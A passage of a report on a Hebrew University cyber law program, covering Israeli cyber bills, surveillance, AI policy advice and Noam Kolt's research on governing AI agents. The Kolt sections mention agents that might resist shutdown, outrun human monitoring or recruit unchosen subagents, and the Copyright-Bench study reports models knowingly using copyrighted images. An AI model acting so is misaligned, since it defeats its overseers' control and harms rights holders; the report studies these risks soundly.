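The government tried again in February 2021, with a shorter bill that would expire after two years. In *Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Housen-Couriel, Mimran and Shany (2021) were much harsher than Shany had been in 2018. They called the government's appeal to the risks of remote work during the pandemic "somewhat insincere". Under the bill, the Directorate could ask a court, without the company present, for access to the company's servers. The company would pay for the intervention, and the Directorate would not be liable for it.

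They mainly objected that the power was probably unnecessary. They had seen no strong sign that companies refused to cooperate in a crisis, so they saw little reason to compel them. They also worried that businesses expecting the state to rescue them would grow careless, and said the bill did not explain how the Directorate would work with other regulators. They wanted a permanent law with better safeguards instead of a temporary one.

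The government made a third attempt in January 2026, when it published a draft bill. *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the draft drew heavily on lessons from recent military operations. The bill passed its first reading in the Knesset on 8 June 2026 with no votes against (*National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*, The Jerusalem Post). It would require "essential organizations" to meet minimum standards and report significant attacks, and would allow binding directives in severe incidents. Government ministries would supervise the organizations in their own fields, under the Directorate's professional guidance. After the first reading, the bill went to committee, and there is no report of a final vote.

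The ministries' role partly addresses the 2021 complaint about other regulators, but this doesn't show that the program persuaded anyone, since the 2018 bill had already proposed a division of labor. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security* lists late legislation among the gaps with which Israel entered the war with Hamas. The critics deserve little of the blame for the delay. Gaby Portnoy, a former head of the Directorate, told The Jerusalem Post that the law took so long because it had to cover the whole country and define the role of every ministry and security agency.

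### Surveillance

The Directorate promised not to collect information about people, but Israel's security services do so routinely. In December 2023, the Justice Ministry published a draft revision of the law that governs the Shin Bet. Amir Cahane, who has studied encryption rights for the program, found in *Expanding Surveillance Powers?* (2024) that the draft would give the government new powers of surveillance and remote interference. Intercepting encrypted messages yields little, so encryption gives an agency more reason to want access to the device itself.

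Shany has studied surveillance through international human rights law. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center lists a project of his on the monitoring of communication networks and the principle of proportionality, under which a state may limit a right only as far as a legitimate aim requires and only if the benefit justifies the harm. He has also written about how the UN Human Rights Committee has handled online surveillance.

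## How did the agenda widen to AI governance?

The program's work on AI grew partly out of its work on cars. A modern car is full of networked computers, so hacking one can be dangerous, and Haim Wismonsky and Shany had a project on cyber threats to "smart cars". The software in self-driving cars can also cause harm without any attacker. Gadi Perl studied how to regulate these cars and wrote a blog post, probably in 2018, on the crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to take over if the software failed, had been looking at her phone. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center lists the study and the post under Perl's name, so both count as the program's own work.

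The center also lists a project on robots by Omri Rachum-Twaig, Ohad Somech and the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf. Its title, "Contextualizing Robot Behavior: Should Robots Become Human Again", suggests that they asked whether the law should judge a robot's conduct as it would a person's. In 2020 Rachum-Twaig published an article on liability for robots that use AI, though it is unclear whether the article came out of this project.

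The project on hate speech used AI as a tool. It built on earlier work at the Israel Democracy Institute by Medzini and Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, who studies media and technology policy. Their *Dealing with Hate Speech on Social Media* had proposed a model to help platforms identify and respond to hate speech. The model has six criteria, each with a scale of severity, so that a platform can match its response to the offense. In *Hate Speech On Social Media*, the computational linguist Omri Abend, Shwartz Altshuler and Shany planned to test and improve the model at the center. They would first try it on posts that Facebook's human moderators had removed or marked as hate speech, then train a machine-learning system to classify such posts and measure where it failed. Finally, they would recommend how platforms should combine human and machine moderation.

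People would therefore write the definitions and choose the penalties, while the machine sorted posts. The plan left open who should have the final say over a particular post, which was to be worked out in the last step. One answer appears in the abstract of a separate study, posted on the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's site. In that study, software ranks comments by priority, which leaves people less to sort by hand. The two dangers listed in the abstract are that moderators will rely too much on the software and that it will block lawful speech.

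In this test, agreement with Facebook's moderators would not show that the model was right, and a set of removed posts leaves out the hate speech that the moderators missed. The team also needed Facebook to share its data. Their fallback was to search for harmful posts themselves, but no results seem to have followed.

### Advice on Israel's AI policy

On 30 October 2022 the Israeli government asked for comments on a draft AI policy. The draft rejected a broad AI law of the kind the European Union was preparing. Existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, mostly through non-binding measures, and a government office would share information and coordinate. The center and the Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, sent a joint response signed by Elad Gil of Tachlith and Tal Mimran. The response is undated, but they must have finished it by February 2023, because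 it describes the US Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* as upcoming.

Gil and Mimran agreed that a single broad law would cost Israeli industry too much. But they expected the draft to produce gaps and contradictions, especially for general-purpose AI systems, which belong to no single regulator's field. They asked for a national regulator with binding authority over the others. They also wanted every regulator to use the same method, which they took from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard. Take a machine that diagnoses patients. Officials would first ask three questions:

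- Do the existing rules on medical devices cover it?
- Would applying those rules serve their purpose?
- Does the health ministry have the authority and expertise to decide?

They would then choose whether to allow or restrict the machine while they learned more. They would decide only afterwards whether to extend the old rules, write new ones or set up a new system of regulation.

Their other main request was legal accountability for AI systems that directly affect fundamental rights. They cited social media as a warning. Platforms had used algorithms to filter speech for years with little regulation, and their practices were hard to change by the time governments acted.

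The response is the clearest example of the program applying its cyber work to AI, because Gil and Mimran modeled their proposed national regulator on the role that the 2018 cybersecurity bill gave the National Cyber Directorate. The model was awkward because the Directorate's own powers had met resistance, and a national AI regulator able to overrule ministries would probably have met resistance too. The government's final policy, published in December 2023, kept the field-by-field approach.

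Amir Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler covered the subject at much greater length in *Human, Machine, State* (2023), a Hebrew primer on AI regulation. The center lists an "AI Policy Document" by Shwartz Altshuler with almost the same title, so the two are probably connected. But Shwartz Altshuler works at the Israel Democracy Institute and Cahane used to, so the institute may deserve most of the credit for the book.

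Michael Sierra, a doctoral student of Shany and David Levi-Faur, is studying regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. The regulator can observe how a technology behaves before writing permanent rules for it. One risk is that the company will advertise its place in the sandbox as a seal of approval. Sierra also studies intermediaries, bodies such as auditors (or the insurers in Levi-Faur's project) that stand between a regulator and the companies it regulates.

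At the National Digital Agency, Cedric Sabbah develops rules for how government ministries use AI and aligns them with international standards, including those of the OECD. The center's link to this work is through Sabbah personally, and there is no sign that the center's advice shaped the agency's policy.

### Digital human rights and the right to a human decision

Shany came to AI through human rights. He and Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky had a project at the center on "re-conceptualizing" digital rights, which they sorted into three generations. The first consists of familiar rights, such as privacy, adapted to life online. The second consists of new rights, such as access to the internet. The third changes who holds rights and duties, so that technology companies might owe people some of what only states owe them now. Shany's European Research Council group, Three Generations of Digital Human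 Rights, is named after this scheme. The idea took shape at the center, but another grant pays for most of the work on it.

Shany has also argued that international law should recognize a right to a human decision, which would let people insist that a human being make certain decisions that seriously affect them. If software rejects a woman's claim for disability benefits, for example, she may get no reasons she can dispute, and perhaps nobody has thought about her case. The GDPR already contains a limited version of the right. It restricts purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as when the person has consented.

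One objection is that human decisions are often worse. Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argued in 2020 that none of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision, and that people would be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. Adding a human may also achieve little, as with the safety driver in Tempe. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites Crootof and two colleagues on the circularity of asking humans to monitor systems meant to outperform them.

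This objection is strongest where accuracy is nearly all that matters, as in reading a medical scan. It is weaker for something like a prison sentence, where many people would want a judge to take responsibility even if software made fewer mistakes.

The same problem is most serious in war, and Mimran studies how to regulate AI on the battlefield. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If software proposes a target and an officer has only seconds to review it, the officer may do little more than approve the software's choice. Mimran has affiliations besides the center, including Tachlith and Shany's European project, so it is hard to say which of them this research belongs to.

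### Kolt's argument about AI agents

Noam Kolt's work is closest to AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. *Governing AI Agents* is about systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Kolt's running example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves out important details, such as what the agent may sell, how it may market its products and when it should check back with the user.

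Kolt starts from the fact that people have always delegated work to other people, so economists and courts already know a lot about how delegation goes wrong. An agent usually knows things that the principal, the person it works for, does not. It has to interpret vague instructions, and it may serve someone else's interests or hand the work to subagents the principal never chose. Under the common law of agency, a human agent must therefore disclose important facts, interpret instructions reasonably and act loyally, and can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent. Kolt uses these rules as an analogy and does not claim that they already bind AI agents. The leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

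He then argues that the usual ways of enforcing such duties work badly on machines:

1. *Incentives.* A bonus or a fine means nothing to software that does not care about money. Developers could build an agent that did care, but it would then have interests of its own that might conflict with the user's. And an AI agent often fails because it cannot do a task well, which no bonus would fix.
2. *Monitoring.* AI agents may act too fast, and in too many places at once, for people to follow. Other AI systems could watch them, but those systems could fail in the same ways.
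3. *Enforcement.* Prison and disgrace do not deter software. Users can shut an agent down, but this may be costly if a business depends on it, and some agents might resist. An agent designed to value its freedom, so that the threat of losing it would work as a deterrent, would have more reason to resist.

The first step seems the weakest. Developers reward and penalize AI systems during training, so incentives do have an equivalent, though it applies before anyone uses the system. The point about competence also matters less as agents improve. In early 2025 Kolt could still write that they were not yet able to arrange a whole foreign vacation by themselves. Monitoring problems get worse as agents improve, so that part of the argument has held up better.

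Kolt concludes that AI agents need new rules and new technical systems, built on three principles. *Inclusivity* means an agent should consider people other than its user, since a perfectly loyal agent could help its user cheat others. *Visibility* means outsiders should be able to see what agents do, for example through identifiers that show when an agent is involved. *Liability* means deciding in advance which of the people who build, run or use an agent must pay for the harm it causes.

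The first principle is in tension with the duty of loyalty that Kolt takes from agency law. He asks whose interests an AI agent should serve when users, companies and the public disagree, and leaves the question open. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which appeared at about the same time, has the narrower aim of using agency law to improve how developers train AI agents for settings that depend on trust.

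### Law as a guide for alignment

A year later, Kolt offered a partial answer in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey with 17 authors. It proposes using law in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Companies now mostly write the rules for their own models, with little public input. Laws in a democracy at least come from a process that the public can watch and change, and courts have tested them in real disputes.

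The survey describes three ways to use law. An AI system could obey the laws that would apply to a human doing the same job. It could borrow methods judges use to interpret unclear rules, for instance when its instructions say only "respect privacy". Or its designers could copy legal structures, such as the limits agency law puts on an agent's authority. Kolt and colleagues present this as a minimum standard that does not replace laws that hold companies liable.

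The difficulties are serious, and the survey discusses many of them. Some laws are unjust, and a system that refused to follow the worst of them would need a way to identify them. One suggestion is to fall back on international human rights, which is Shany's field. Many laws also assume a human actor. Criminal law often depends on intent, which may not apply to software, and lawmakers set speed limits knowing that people will sometimes break them in an emergency. A system might also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

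In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested the first approach on American copyright law. They asked 11 AI models to choose pictures for a website, for merchandise such as T-shirts, and for a presentation to investors. Of the 200 photographs available, half were free to use, from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted, from a stock agency. The researchers paired photographs that looked alike, so a model had to open the copyright information attached to the file to tell reliably which one it was allowed to use. They ran each combination of task and instruction 240 times and gave the same tasks to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often a copyrighted picture was chosen for the website in some of these tests.

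| | Copyright not mentioned | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than random choice, which would give a copyrighted picture about half the time. The researchers read 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45, the model never opened the copyright information. In about 25, it opened the information but used the picture anyway, sometimes assuming that the user must already have the rights.

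A simple reminder helped every model a great deal, so most of the failures were not due to a lack of ability. Surprisingly, the last column shows that the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google complied more often when the user told them not to worry about licenses, perhaps because any mention of copyright prompted them to check. The open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, complied less. Hui and colleagues suggest that these models put the user's wishes ahead of the law. That would explain indifference to copyright, but an indifferent model should have a rate near 50%, and Llama-4-Scout's was well above that.

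The comparison with people is less reliable than the rest. If each person did one task, each figure in the first row is based on only about 15 people. The newest models tested date from December 2025, so current ones may do better.

Kolt did most of this work outside the center. He leads a separate group at the Hebrew University, the Governance of AI Lab, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Noam Kolt*. The lab existed by May 2025, when he spoke at an event announced in Harvard Law School's *Legal Frameworks for Governing AI Agents* (2025). Both 2026 papers credit the lab and three funders: the Israel Science Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. *Copyright-Bench* began in a fellowship program on AI risks. None of Kolt's three papers gives the center as his affiliation, although Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Noam Kolt* already listed him in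 July 2024.

### Has the center itself changed?

The center's membership has changed a good deal, and about a third of the biographies on its site now mention work on AI. Noa Mor, for example, has studied how large language models can leave out speakers of languages with little presence online, partly as a member of Shany's European project. Einat Albin leads a project on AI at work, studying what legal duties technology companies should have alongside employers. Shira Sheinenzon is writing a doctorate on user safety in AI models. Kolt and another member, Michal Shur-Ofry, who studies law and complexity, wrote *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) with Reuven Cohen. They argue that AI systems are hard to govern partly because, as in other complex systems, nobody can easily predict the behavior of the whole from its parts.

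The project list has changed less. Only one of its 21 projects has AI in the title, although several others deal with robots or algorithms.

The stated mission has not changed. In August 2026 the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's "About" page still said that the program studied "the prevention and regulation of cyber threats and related law enforcement challenges", and it did not mention AI. This probably reflects neglect more than a decision to avoid AI, because the same page called the program "new" nearly ten years after it began. But the center has also put its name to little of its members' AI work, apart from the response to the government's draft policy, which is the main exception. Kolt could probably have written all of his papers without the center.
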